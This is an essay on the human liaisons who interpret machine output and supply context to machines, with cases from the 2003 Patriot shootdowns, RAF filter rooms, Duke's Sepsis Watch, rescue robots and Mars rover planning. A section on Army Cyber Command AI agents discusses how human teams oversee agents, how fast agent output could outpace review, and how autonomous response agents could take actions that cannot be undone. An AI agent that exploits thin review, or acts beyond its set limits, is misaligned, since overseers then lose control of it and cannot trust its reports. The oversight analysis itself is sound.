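The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's account. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

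The battery was working almost alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters and other units through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought a better understanding of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Liaison staff were present at the land and air headquarters and at the local Air Force control centre, but anything they knew had to reach the crew through that relay.

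US Central Command put more weight on the IFF failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises Central Command's finding that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The hold was apparently meant to give commanders a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the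 first available launcher fired. The interceptor reached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

Hawley says that the director either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applied to the Tornado the idea that accidents of this kind most often happen when a controller's understanding of a process no longer matches the process itself. The idea fits this case because the director knew where the launchers were in the sequence but was wrong about what came next.

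### Would a liaison have helped?

| What people lacked | Who had it | Could a liaison have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado was on its way home | Air planners and controllers | Yes, if the battery had a good enough link |
| Its IFF was not answering | Apparently nobody | No, unless somebody had checked it after take-off |
| Where the batteries were and how far they could shoot, when planners wrote the return routes | The missile units | Yes, during planning |
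| The software could mistake aircraft for missiles | People who had seen the test results | Yes, before the war |
| A ready launcher would fire at once | Presumably the battery crews | Yes, by asking about the mode |

In the Tornado's case, the link was missing at the battery's end. A liaison at the control centre might have known that two aircraft were coming home, but would have had about a minute to learn of the battery's suspicion and send an answer back through the relay. The better chance came earlier, when planners could have routed returning aircraft around the batteries. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry suspected that poor communications had made the codes harder to get, though the codes presumably wouldn't have helped if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power.

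In the F/A-18 case, the director used the link to order the launchers made ready. The order arrived intact and the launchers went to ready. A liaison who could only relay messages would have passed on the same fatal order, but one with authority to question it could have asked what the launchers would do once they were ready.

Some of the causes had little to do with liaison. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases. The British inquiry criticised the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile as too broad for the threat in Iraq, since it covered many types from around the world. A liaison could have warned the crew about that definition but couldn't have rewritten it.

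Even a good warning might not have changed the crew's mind. Hawley found that the Army had put inexperienced people in key posts and taught crews to trust the system without question. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it saw, but the crews' training didn't cover this. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports a briefing in which the Army said Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army also called for air defence controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft, which is another way to close such a gap besides using a liaison.

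### When holding fire goes too far

After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority when he wrote in 2017.

The eleven engagements give a rough idea of the trade-off. Making every launch wait for outside approval might have saved both aircraft, but it could also have let through some of the nine ballistic missiles. A hold only on launches against supposed anti-radiation missiles would have affected just the one that destroyed the Tornado. It wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, and it would have left the batteries exposed if Iraq had fired real anti-radiation missiles. The narrower hold looks better in hindsight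 than it could have in March 2003, but specifying the action and the kind of evidence is still a sensible way to limit a hold.

The rules must also cover lost communication. Under the U.S. Army manual, a brigade's fire direction centre that has the authority to approve or reject its units' engagements does so unless it loses all communication with them. In 2003, the self-defence rules let a nearly isolated battery fire when it had the least information about nearby aircraft. Some permission of this kind may be unavoidable, since a battery under attack can't always call for help. But the people who grant it should decide what checks a crew can still make when it has a poor view of the situation.

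The Army has since added more oversight of launch decisions and taught trainees to query the computer's classifications, which gives operators some of a liaison's authority to question. In 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short, and similar errors continued to appear in tests when events did not follow the script. A newer network is meant to combine sensors and weapons across units, and an air defence journal on DVIDS describes it as the replacement for Patriot's command posts. If it works, fewer batteries should be as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado, though someone will still have to notice when the shared picture is wrong.

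### The officer who looks after the channel

The Joint Interface Control Officer works for a joint task force, and plans and manages the data links that feed this shared picture from its aircraft, ships and ground units. The U.S. Army manual describes similar work by an interface control officer, who directs which units join and leave the network, changes frequencies, and approves filters on the data. A separate track data coordinator sorts out errors in the tracks, such as duplicate reports of one object by two units.

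These officers try to prevent data loops, in which a unit receives the same information by two paths or gets its own report back from another source. On a screen, the repeated report could look like independent confirmation. Removing the loop makes the picture more reliable without anyone having to identify the object.

The Joint Interface Control Officer is therefore not a liaison in the strict sense. The officer makes sure that a track reaches the people who need it, but someone else has to explain that the track is a late tanker. Seniority doesn't change this, because the officer can have a lot of authority over the network and none over what a crew does with the information.

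A liaison needs to know what the network's manager has done. A filter can keep a track off a crew's display, and a battery that has dropped off the network misses the updates everyone else sees. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 the communication links and the means of matching tracks between systems were missing. Careful management could not have delivered data to a battery whose equipment was still in transit, but a warning that the battery was cut off would have been useful to anyone sending aircraft past it.

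### Agents at Army Cyber Command

US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, is testing a looser arrangement with AI agents. According to MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, the command's Task Force Lexington began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. The command has since started to map out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said on 12 October that every machine team checks in daily with a human team, which reviews the machine team's work and has the machine team retrained if necessary.

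The agents' authority grows one task at a time. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Each agent has the same work role as a person, so the board can at least compare its work with a familiar job. For now, a human stays in the loop for all the work.

The two sides surely share some context at the daily check-in, but its stated purpose is supervision. Eubank described meetings between teams but did not name a person or agent whose job is to find what each side is missing, so the arrangement is similar to a liaison post but does not meet the strict definition.

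He said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Neither account of the talk includes an error rate or the number of mistakes the human teams caught. If he is right, that speed also creates a problem for the check-in, because an agent would produce three months of an officer's work between meetings. The human team would have to review a small sample or trust the agent's own summary.

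Daily meetings suit analysis better than emergencies. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that respond to intrusions on their own within limits set by human operators. MeriTalk reported that the first awards were due on 16 October. If such an agent has to act in seconds, people must give it context beforehand, including which systems it must never disconnect. They can correct the limits at the next day's check-in, but they can't undo the agent's response.

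### Experts inside the units

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force is clearer about where its experts will work. GenAI.mil is the department's platform for generative AI tools. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI office announced a 180-day pilot that would place technical experts in operational units, as Collins reported in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (2026). An Army captain and an Air Force captain lead it. If the 180 days began with the announcement, the pilot ends in mid-November.

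The experts sit with the people who use the software, much like the technicians the insurance company moved into its claims office. But they are assigned to build AI into the unit's work, so they may leave once the tool runs well. A liaison to the same unit would stay and tell the staff, for instance, that this morning's summary left out a brigade because the brigade's report arrived late. Nothing in the announcement gave the experts the right to halt an agent or refuse its output.

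By July, the task force had people with the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg. Collins, in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026), relays a Pentagon office's claim that they were there to cut workflows from days to minutes. This describes a purpose more than a measured result, and it includes no before-and-after error counts. The team also came first of 57 in a software-building contest, which is evidence that its members can build software quickly but little evidence about whether a unit makes better decisions with them present.

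A fair test would compare similar units with and without an embedded expert, counting mistakes as well as hours. It would also measure performance after the expert leaves. If performance falls, the expert was probably supplying context that the tool still lacks.

### Decision rights for the convoy's liaison

The convoy's commander can settle most of these questions before the convoy moves. In this invented example, the liaison sits with the commander and has a voice line to the drone's operator. The liaison may hold the convoy briefly but may not direct the drone or authorise fire.

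| Situation | What the liaison may do | Who decides | If the commander is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid agency reports a late delivery | Relay it at once, with any doubt attached | Nobody needs to approve the message | Tell the deputy and the officer in the lead vehicle |
| The drone's report is old or unclear | Question the operator about its age, the software's mode and what the drone will do next | The operator decides whether another look is safe | Ask the operator as usual |
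| An unknown vehicle is approaching the crossing | Hold the convoy once, for up to 15 minutes | The commander may end or extend the hold | The officer in the lead vehicle decides when the time runs out |
| The commander wants to lift a hold on the drone's automatic functions | Ask the operator what the drone will do when the hold ends, and relay the answer | The commander | The hold stays in place |
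| A closer look would take the drone outside its airspace | Request permission and explain why | The airspace approver | Send the request directly to the approver |
| The convoy and the fuel truck need the road at the same time | Report the clash to both sides | The officer with authority over the road | Take it to that officer |
| Someone proposes firing on the truck | Say that it may belong to an aid agency, and get an acknowledgement | The commander, under the rules of engagement | Nobody fires except in self-defence |

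The truck was 12 minutes from the crossing, so a 15-minute hold gives it time to arrive or turn off before the convoy moves. With a shorter hold, the convoy could move forward just as the truck got there. If the convoy comes under fire, the officer in the lead vehicle may break the hold without waiting for the liaison to agree.

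## Turning machine output into information people can use

At 11:40 the drone's software sends the convoy's liaison one line reporting a vehicle eight kilometres south of the crossing, heading north at 40 kilometres an hour, with a score of 0.82. The commander can't do much with this because the score could be the probability that the vehicle is a truck or that it's a threat, and the line doesn't include the age of the position or who owns the vehicle.

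Six steps turn such a line into something the commander can use:

1. Receive the report. Note when the sensor saw the object, which may be earlier than when the message arrived, and separate what the machine measured (a position, a speed) from what it inferred (a truck).
2. Check the report against other sources, such as the aid agencies' schedule, the drone's operator or a second camera.
3. Resolve conflicts. Decide whether two reports describe one object or two. If they describe one object and disagree, choose between them or pass on the disagreement.
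4. Attach confidence, once to the observation and once to the explanation, because the liaison may be sure of the first and guessing at the second.
5. Say what the report means for this listener and the decision in front of them.
6. Confirm that the listener has understood, preferably by hearing what they now intend to do.

The operator tells the liaison that the position is two minutes old and that 0.82 is the software's confidence that the vehicle is a truck. In two minutes the vehicle has covered about 1.3 kilometres, so it is now ten minutes from the crossing. The liaison tells the commander that it's probably a truck, that it will reach the crossing at about the same time as the convoy, and that it could be the late fuel delivery, though nobody has seen its markings. The commander replies, "Then we hold until the drone has seen the markings." That answer shows that the commander understood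 the uncertainty. If the commander had said, "Good, it's only the fuel," the liaison would have had to repeat that nobody has seen the markings.

When time is short, the liaison may have to complete all six steps in a few seconds. It is tempting to skip the check and leave out the confidence level because the message sounds better without them, but the commander then takes the software's guess as something the liaison knows.

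### The filter room

In 1940 the Royal Air Force had a room full of people to carry out the first four steps. They interpreted reports from the new radar stations along Britain's coast before the reports reached fighter commanders.

The RAF first tried to display aircraft positions with a machine. An operator's recollections in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describe a device at Fighter Command's headquarters that was meant to show each aircraft as a bright spot on a map. It was so unreliable in the first exercise that the staff soon replaced it with the telephone. Then, as the number of stations grew, several of them reported the same aircraft. As DeGering recounts in *Radar Contact*, the RAF set up an experimental room for an exercise in August 1937 to sort out the reports from three stations, and called the work filtering.

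The duplicates arose because the stations' ranges overlapped. Dowding (1946) gives their spacing and range in *The Battle of Britain*, a despatch he wrote in 1941 after leading Fighter Command through the battle. The main stations stood about 30 miles apart and could detect aircraft about 80 miles away on average. An aircraft 40 miles off a straight coast would be in range of every station within about 69 miles up or down the shore, since √(80² − 40²) ≈ 69. Four or five stations could therefore detect it, and each might report a different position.

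### From the station to the filter table

A report began as a mark on a glass tube. The operator found the aircraft's distance by moving a cursor to the mark along a scale that, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, ran to 200 miles. Radar Pages' *RAF Radar Home* describes how the operator then read the direction from a second instrument, the station's staff plotted the position on a gridded board, and a teller telephoned the grid reference to the filter room, where each group of stations had its own plotter.

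A grid reference had one letter and four digits and identified a single square kilometre, but the measurement behind it could be much less accurate. A five-degree error in direction, for example, would place an aircraft 80 miles away about seven miles from its true position. The reference looked equally exact whether the measurement was good or bad, so the people at the filter table had to judge for themselves how far to trust it.

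Bunker 13's *Blakelaw Filter Room*, an undated account of a room in the north-east of England, says that filter officers knew how each station was sited and judged its accuracy from that. They then worked out the position, height and number of the aircraft from the overlapping reports. At the busiest times an officer might have to update fifty tracks within a minute, and most of the men over thirty were too slow and had to leave the table. The Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers' *Understanding The Dowding System* adds that the room gave each track its own reference, so that everyone further along could be sure they were discussing the same raid.

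A filterer also had to decide when a few plots amounted to a track. Putting an arrow on the table after the first plot or two saved time but could send fighters the wrong way. Waiting for another plot might remove the doubt, but the bombers would be closer by then.

### Friend or foe

A filtered track still didn't show whose aircraft it was. Dowding considered telling friends from enemies the room's most difficult and most important task, because a mistake could waste a flight or set off sirens for nothing. Officers from Bomber Command and Coastal Command were on duty in the room at all hours, with all the available information about their own aircraft's operations. They come closest of anyone in the chain to liaisons in the strict sense, because their job was to connect the objects radar detected with the squadrons' plans. During 1940, an electrical device that altered the echo from British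 aircraft began to do part of this work automatically.

Flight plans helped identify aircraft only while pilots kept to them. *The Scope and Purpose of the Filter Room*, an Imperial War Museums catalogue entry, describes a film that the RAF sponsored in 1944. A Spitfire on a weather flight falls well behind schedule, and its pilot doesn't report the delay. The officer with the flight list is therefore using outdated information, and the filter room staff plot the Spitfire as an enemy. Other Spitfires go up to intercept it and find its pilot singing to himself. Meanwhile, a plotter asks whether another track is really friendly. It belongs to a German bomber, but the staff change the label only after bombs fall on Harwich. These scenes are staged, but the RAF must have thought them plausible enough to show.

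At Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a true piece of context did far more harm. Operators at an American radar station detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they reached the island and telephoned a report. The officer who took the call knew that a flight of American bombers was due that day, but not where it was. He concluded that the radar had found the bombers, which were in fact still far to the east. Like the late fuel delivery in the truck case, the expected flight was a sensible explanation, but he accepted it without a second fact to test it, such as the bombers' position.

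### From the table to the pilot

Once the room had a track, tellers telephoned it simultaneously to Dowding's operations room next door and to the relevant regional headquarters, called Groups, and their smaller Sectors. Dowding's room had a large map with counters in three colours, one for each five-minute period. The colours showed plotters which counters were old, and they removed each one after 15 minutes. A German bomber flying at 250 miles an hour covers more than 60 miles in that time, so an old counter could be worse than no counter. The colours were a simple way to show how much confidence to place in each position without anyone having to say it.

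One raid then led to different messages for different people, none of whom had to know what each radar station had reported. A Group commander had to choose which Sector should meet the raid and how many fighters to use. A Sector commander needed to see the raid and his own fighters on one table. The pilots got a course and a height. Police and fire stations in Norwich got "10. Norwich. Yellow.", a private caution that a raid was within 20 minutes' flying time. If the raid still threatened the district about five minutes later, a red warning followed and the sirens sounded.

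The pilots' code was short enough to memorise. "Vector 230" meant a course of 230 degrees and "Angels 18" meant a height of 18,000 feet. When the Germans seemed to be using the heights they overheard, Dowding changed the code so that "Angels 18" meant 21,000 feet. German fighters diving on a British patrol were then sometimes attacked from above. But a pilot who had missed the change would have flown 3,000 feet too low, even if he heard the message perfectly.

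### Delays and remaining errors

According to a report on the 1937 exercise, quoted by DeGering, a Sector needed one plot a minute for each raid. Even if a plot arrived instantly, a bomber at 250 miles an hour would move just over four miles before the next one. The time spent reading, telephoning and filtering added to that distance. According to a post on a hobby forum, *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain*, official reports described a delay of up to four minutes from central filtering. The same bomber would fly about 17 miles in that time.

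A forum post is weak evidence for the four-minute figure. But according to the same post, a good pilot could spot enemy aircraft from no more than three miles away. If that's roughly right, even a one-minute delay was a problem. Controllers could compensate by projecting the raid forward along its course. In prewar trials this became easy when bombers flew straight, but it was much harder when they turned, because the plots kept showing the old heading for a while.

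Several errors got through even when everyone did the work well. Dowding thought that radar estimates of the number of aircraft were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent, which could mean that a formation of 20 appeared as 80 or 100. Yet he believed that the estimates of German strength were probably too low on days of heavy fighting, when whole formations may have escaped notice. The main stations couldn't detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, and the smaller stations that filled this gap couldn't measure height accurately. Once a raid crossed the coast, only the Observer Corps could follow it, by eye or, at night and when the aircraft were above cloud, by sound.

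The filter room could also block information. According to the Association of RAF Fighter Control Officers, observers could report only on tracks that the room had already created, so an aircraft that slipped past the radar might stay off the tables even when an observer could see it. All the radar reports passed through this one room, which sometimes had to ask stations to stop reporting. The RAF split the room's work among the Groups from the end of 1940, according to a later Fighter Command despatch in The London Gazette.

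It's hard to say how much of Fighter Command's success came from filtering. Dowding reported successful interceptions on "a good percentage of occasions by day", but he was judging his own system. In December 1939, a German radar near the coast detected a small force of British bombers an hour before they arrived, but its operators had no way to contact the fighters. More than 100 German fighters took off, and fewer than half found the bombers. This failure shows that radar alone wasn't enough, though better telephone lines might have helped the Germans as much as a filter room.

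### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Fighter controllers relied on other people for all their information about a distant raid. But an emergency doctor has often already seen the patient, so a person who relays a computer's warning may be contradicting the doctor's own judgement.

Nurses at Duke University's hospital were in this position. Sepsis is a deadly but treatable complication of infection that is hard to diagnose and critical to catch early. A team at Duke built Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning (software that learns patterns from large amounts of past data) to estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. It went live in the emergency department in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Rapid response nurses, who usually help when a patient anywhere in the hospital gets worse, received the risk scores and then telephoned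 the emergency doctors.

These nurses fit the strict definition of a liaison better than most of the filter room's staff did, because the hospital had given them the job of connecting a model with a doctor. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the tool broke existing arrangements in the hospital and how people had to do "repair work" to mend them before the tool could work as intended.

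### What a risk score means

Someone has to interpret a model's score before using it to justify a phone call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, and that a model flags 80% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

| | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 50 | 40 |
| Without sepsis | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

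Only 40 of the 135 flagged patients, about 30%, have sepsis. A doctor who has heard that the model catches 80% of cases may think each alert has an 80% chance of being right, and may start ignoring the alerts after a few false alarms. A nurse who knows the real proportion can explain that about one in three flagged patients has sepsis, which is still six times the rate among all emergency patients.

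Checking can raise that figure. If the nurse finds a sign that is three times as common among flagged patients with sepsis as among flagged patients without it, the odds of sepsis rise from 40:95 to 120:95, a probability of about 56%. This works only if the model hasn't already used the sign. If the model has already counted the patient's temperature, finding the same temperature in the record adds nothing, even if it seems to confirm the alert. Calling the bedside nurse to ask how the patient looks is more likely to add something new.

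### What the nurses added, and the problem of rank

Doctors were sometimes indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED. They asked why the software had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said she didn't have a good answer because the warning came from an algorithm. Rank made this harder, because nurses who couldn't explain the evidence were now calling doctors to suggest they look again. The tool challenged long-established power relations between doctors and nurses, according to a PS News (2023) report on Elish and Watkins's research.

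The nurses responded by developing new routines that made the warnings more acceptable. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* says that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. The software lacked this information about the people it interrupted, but a nurse who knows when a doctor is likely to be free can call when the doctor can act.

This invented call shows how a nurse might raise a warning with a doctor who outranks them. "Sepsis Watch has put your patient in bed 12 at high risk. It's right about one time in three. The nurse there says he's become confused since you saw him. Could you take another look?" The call gives the doctor a fact to check in person and leaves the decision to them. The nurse mentions the confusion as a reason to look at the patient. It isn't the model's reason for the score, and presenting it that way would give the doctor a false idea of what the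 model can detect.

Doctors often have to act without a full explanation of what is happening inside a patient. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in its title. A warning without reasons can therefore still be useful, because a doctor can learn how often such warnings are right. But somebody has to keep that record and tell the doctor, and on a busy shift that will probably be the person who calls with the warning.

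### Why the work was easy to overlook

Elish told WIRED that people often overlook what staff like Sarro contribute. I'd expect this, because the work leaves almost no trace when it succeeds. Records might show a score and then a doctor's order, as if the score had led straight to the order. If the nurse delayed a call by ten minutes so that the doctor could give it full attention, the delay might even look like a fault.

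Nobody is likely to set aside time for work that doesn't appear in the records. If a hospital copies the software but leaves out the nurses, its doctors may ignore the alerts, and the hospital may then blame the model. It would be sensible to include the checking and explaining in the job description, along with the phone call.

The evidence comes from one health system and from people close to the project. Elish and several members of Duke's innovation institute co-wrote the paper by Sendak and colleagues. Her early observations at Duke drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of watching the wards, as part of research that eventually ran for two years. Being close to the project surely helped her see work that an outsider would have missed, but it also makes an independent study elsewhere more valuable.

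WIRED reported in about 2020 that Duke was still using the tool, and gave the nurses much of the credit. Staff had therefore accepted it, at least for its first two years, but that doesn't establish that patients did better. Even if deaths fell after November 2018, the model, the nurses' calls and any general improvement in sepsis care could all have contributed. To find out what the nurses added, a hospital could send some alerts straight to doctors and others through a nurse, then compare how soon patients were treated, how many received unnecessary antibiotics, and how many died.

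### Who watches a rescue robot's camera

A crew using a robot in a collapsed building has to decide who interprets the camera images. Driving through rubble takes a lot of attention, and a driver watching a cable on the floor may miss a hand in the dust. Jennifer Burke and Robin Murphy studied two-person crews for rescue robots, in which the second person can concentrate on the images. With a small drone, the pilot flies while a mission specialist looks for victims or damage. The specialist is a liaison, rather than just a camera operator, only if the job includes telling the rest of the team what the images mean.

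Joshua Peschel and Murphy examined whether the specialist should have a dedicated display or share the pilot's. A shared screen makes conversation easy because each person knows the other can see the same crack in the wall. But the pilot needs height and battery readings and a view of obstacles, while the specialist may want to freeze the picture and zoom in on a doorway. A dedicated screen lets the specialist do that without blocking the pilot's view. However, if the specialist then mentions "the doorway on the left", the pilot may not know which doorway that is, because the pilot's screen now shows a different view.

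Fighter Command's filterers worked over a crowded table covered with conflicting plots, and the film shows the room full of people talking at once. The operations rooms had separate tables with only the finished tracks, and they look much calmer in the film. The tracks were numbered so that people at the two tables could discuss the same raid. A drone crew could do something similar by giving the specialist a dedicated screen and a button that puts a numbered marker on both pictures.

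### The same advice from a robot

*When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) tested whether people treat information differently when it comes from a robot. Pairs of people searched a computer-simulated burning building for victims. In each pair, a mission commander led the search and logged the victims, and a safety officer watched gas levels and decided which areas were safe. A navigator could direct the pair to victims but answered only when one of them asked for suggestions.

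In some trials the navigator was a researcher whom the pair took for another participant. In others it was a robot, and a hidden experimenter chose its replies from a recorded list, such as a suggestion to make a U-turn at the next intersection. The human and the robot offered the same information. Every pair worked with both, in trials of three minutes. (The methods section counts 21 pairs and the abstract 22.)

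| Measure | Human navigator | Robot navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Seconds stopped to discuss and plan | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The difference in victims could easily be due to chance. The difference in stopping was statistically significant, though five seconds is a small part of a three-minute trial. The paper also describes the same measure as time when the pair stopped communicating. Mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human. Safety officers, who had little to do with the navigator, showed no clear difference in trust. Neither group reported a higher workload with the robot.

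The researchers also recorded brain activity and found slightly more synchrony between partners at some sites when they worked with the robot. At one site the measure was 0.373 with the human and 0.382 with the robot. They compared many sites and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a few such differences would probably appear by chance. Pairs with more synchrony found fewer victims, which is a reason not to treat synchrony as a sign of good teamwork.

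This suggests that people can be less receptive to the same advice when it comes from a machine, though it didn't test a liaison, because nobody stood between the navigator and the commander. A liaison who relays a machine's suggestion in their own voice may therefore get it accepted faster, which helps when the machine is right but not when it is wrong. The liaison has to say which part came from the machine so that the listener can decide how much to trust it.

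### Which steps carry over

Some of this work is the same in any operation. A filterer, a nurse and a mission specialist all have to know how old the machine's information is, how the machine tends to go wrong, and what the listener is about to decide. They also all have to check the machine's output, but the useful source differs. The filter room needed flight plans, a nurse may need a colleague's impression of the patient, and a mission specialist may need only a second look from another angle. In each case the best check doesn't depend on the data the machine has already used.

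Merging positions from several sensors mattered in 1940 because the stations' coverage overlapped. A crew with one robot has nothing to merge and can spend that time studying the picture more closely. Identifying friendly aircraft from a list of flights works only where someone keeps the list and is told about changes. Callers at Duke had to take rank into account because the people they called were senior to them and had their own opinions. By contrast, a pilot who heard "Vector 230" turned without asking for the evidence because Fighter Command had already established the controller's authority.

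When a liaison passes on machine output, the level of confidence is the easiest part to lose. A grid reference looked equally precise whether the reading was good or bad, and a doctor who hears only "high risk" can't tell whether the model is right one time in three or nine times in ten. The coloured counters remained usable at the pace of 1940 because they were part of the plot itself. A liaison could likewise include confidence in each message with a few agreed words, such as "seen", "likely" and "guess", provided that everyone has learned what they mean.

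The list also needs a seventh step, correcting the record once the truth is known. When the drone's operator reads the aid agency's name on the truck, the liaison should label the track, tell anyone who has the old version, and note that the software was right this time with a score of 0.82. After fifty such notes, the liaison will know how often a score of 0.82 is right.

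## Giving machines the human context they lack

At 11:15, before the truck appears, the convoy's commander tells the liaison, "Have the drone keep an eye on the south road." But the drone's software takes only a route, a height and a list of things to report, and it doesn't check whether the route is useful.

Getting from the commander's sentence to a useful route takes six steps:

1. Elicit the intent. Ask what result the person wants, why, and what would count as failure.
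2. Make the priorities and limits explicit, including which goal gives way when two of them conflict.
3. Translate them into a form the machine can use, such as a height limit, a ranked list or a paragraph of text, and note what didn't fit.
4. Have the machine state its plan before it acts.
5. Correct the plan, and work out whether the fault lay in the translation or in the original request.
6. Record the change where the machine and the next person will find it, and remove the version it replaces.

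Most of the loss happens in the third step. The drone's software can take an exact height limit, but not a reason such as "because the convoy can't turn round once it's on the crossing". The liaison has to remember whatever the software can't take, since it may determine what to do when something unexpected happens.

### Asking for the reason

An order usually contains only part of what the person wants. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) sorts a rescue operator's intent into six levels, from why to how. The levels below use the truck case as an example.

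| Level | What it covers | In the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | What the situation means | The road is probably in normal use, but an attack is possible |
| Effects | The goals | Get the convoy over the crossing safely |
| Values | Limits and trade-offs | A short delay is acceptable, but harming an aid driver is not |
| Generic plans | The usual courses of action | Hold the convoy and identify the vehicle |
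| Implementation | Control actions | Turn the drone south and zoom in |
| Physical | Commands, sensor feeds and terrain | The camera picture and the ridge beside the road |

"Keep an eye on the south road" is near the bottom of this table, and the liaison has to ask about the rows above it. A machine that tries to infer them has little evidence. In a demonstration by Prem Maben and colleagues, an operator meets debris and backs a ground robot away with a joystick. The operator then decides to find a way round without help from a drone, to save time, and later prioritizes stability over speed. A machine could not infer either choice from the joystick movement alone. The researchers hope that software will eventually infer intent from such records, but so far they have demonstrated a platform for collecting them, without results from participants.

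Asking a commander to choose between two concrete outcomes often works better than asking for a list of priorities. For example, if the drone can't watch both the road and the rear of the convoy, the liaison could ask which to give up.

### From a scientist's aim to a rover's commands

The teams that ran NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on Mars in 2004, went through these steps for nearly every day of work. They couldn't control the rovers in real time because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and a reply takes as long to return. The teams therefore sent a day's commands in one batch and saw the results afterwards.

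A typical day's plan began with the pictures and readings from the day before. Groups of scientists, each with a specialty such as geology or the atmosphere, proposed observations, then met as the Science Operations Working Group to agree on one list. Engineers fitted the list to the rover's time, power and memory. Specialists wrote the commands, and the team checked them together before sending them.

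| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Working group chair | A scientist who led the groups to one agreed list |
| Keeper of the Plan | Entered the agreed observations into the planning software |
| Documentarian | Wrote down what the scientists decided and why |
| Payload uplink lead | Turned the observations for one instrument into its commands |
| Rover planner | Wrote the commands for driving and for the arm |
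| Tactical uplink lead | An engineer who saw the whole set of commands through to transmission |

The payload uplink lead comes closest to a liaison in the strict sense, because the job required knowing both what the scientists wanted and what the instrument could do. The chair was closer to a coordinator, since the main task was to divide the rover's limited time each day among competing groups. John Bresina and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, who described the planning software in 2005, reported that the scientists regularly asked for more than the rover had resources to do.

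William Clancey, a computer scientist at the same centre, argued in *Working on Mars* (2012) that the scientists were the explorers, and that calling the rover a robotic geologist obscured their role. If he is right, people on Earth knew the reasons for each day's work, and the rover received only the steps.

### How a reason survives

Suppose a geologist asks for two close-up pictures of the same patch of rock, one before the rover brushes off the dust and one after, to find out whether a dark band belongs to the rock or to the dust. Then the rover runs short of power, and an engineer has to cut something. The geologist needs both pictures to make the comparison, but the first looks safe to cut because the second will be sharper.

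The team can protect the request by turning the reason for it into constraints that planning software can enforce without any information about dark bands. One picture must be taken before the brushing and one after it, both at the same time of day so that the shadows match, and the plan must include both pictures or neither.

Constraints cover only the cases that somebody foresaw. If the brush jams, "both or neither" removes both pictures, and the question about the band goes unanswered. Someone who knows why the constraint exists might suggest a different instrument that can tell dust from rock. This is a good reason to have the person who writes the commands listen to the scientists' discussion, and to keep a written record that the next day's team can consult.

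The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent years studying the team. In *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015), she describes how it worked by consensus, with the chair checking that the groups were happy with the plan before it went forward. She also saw team members act out the rover's movements, such as holding out an arm to work out what the robotic arm could reach. Acting out the movements is a simple way to do the fourth step when the machine can't explain itself. A colleague who sees the elbow hit an imaginary rock can object before anyone writes a command.

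All this took a large team many hours a day, and few operations could staff it. A rover justifies more checking than a warehouse robot because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars and no mechanic can reach it.

### A language model plans a drive

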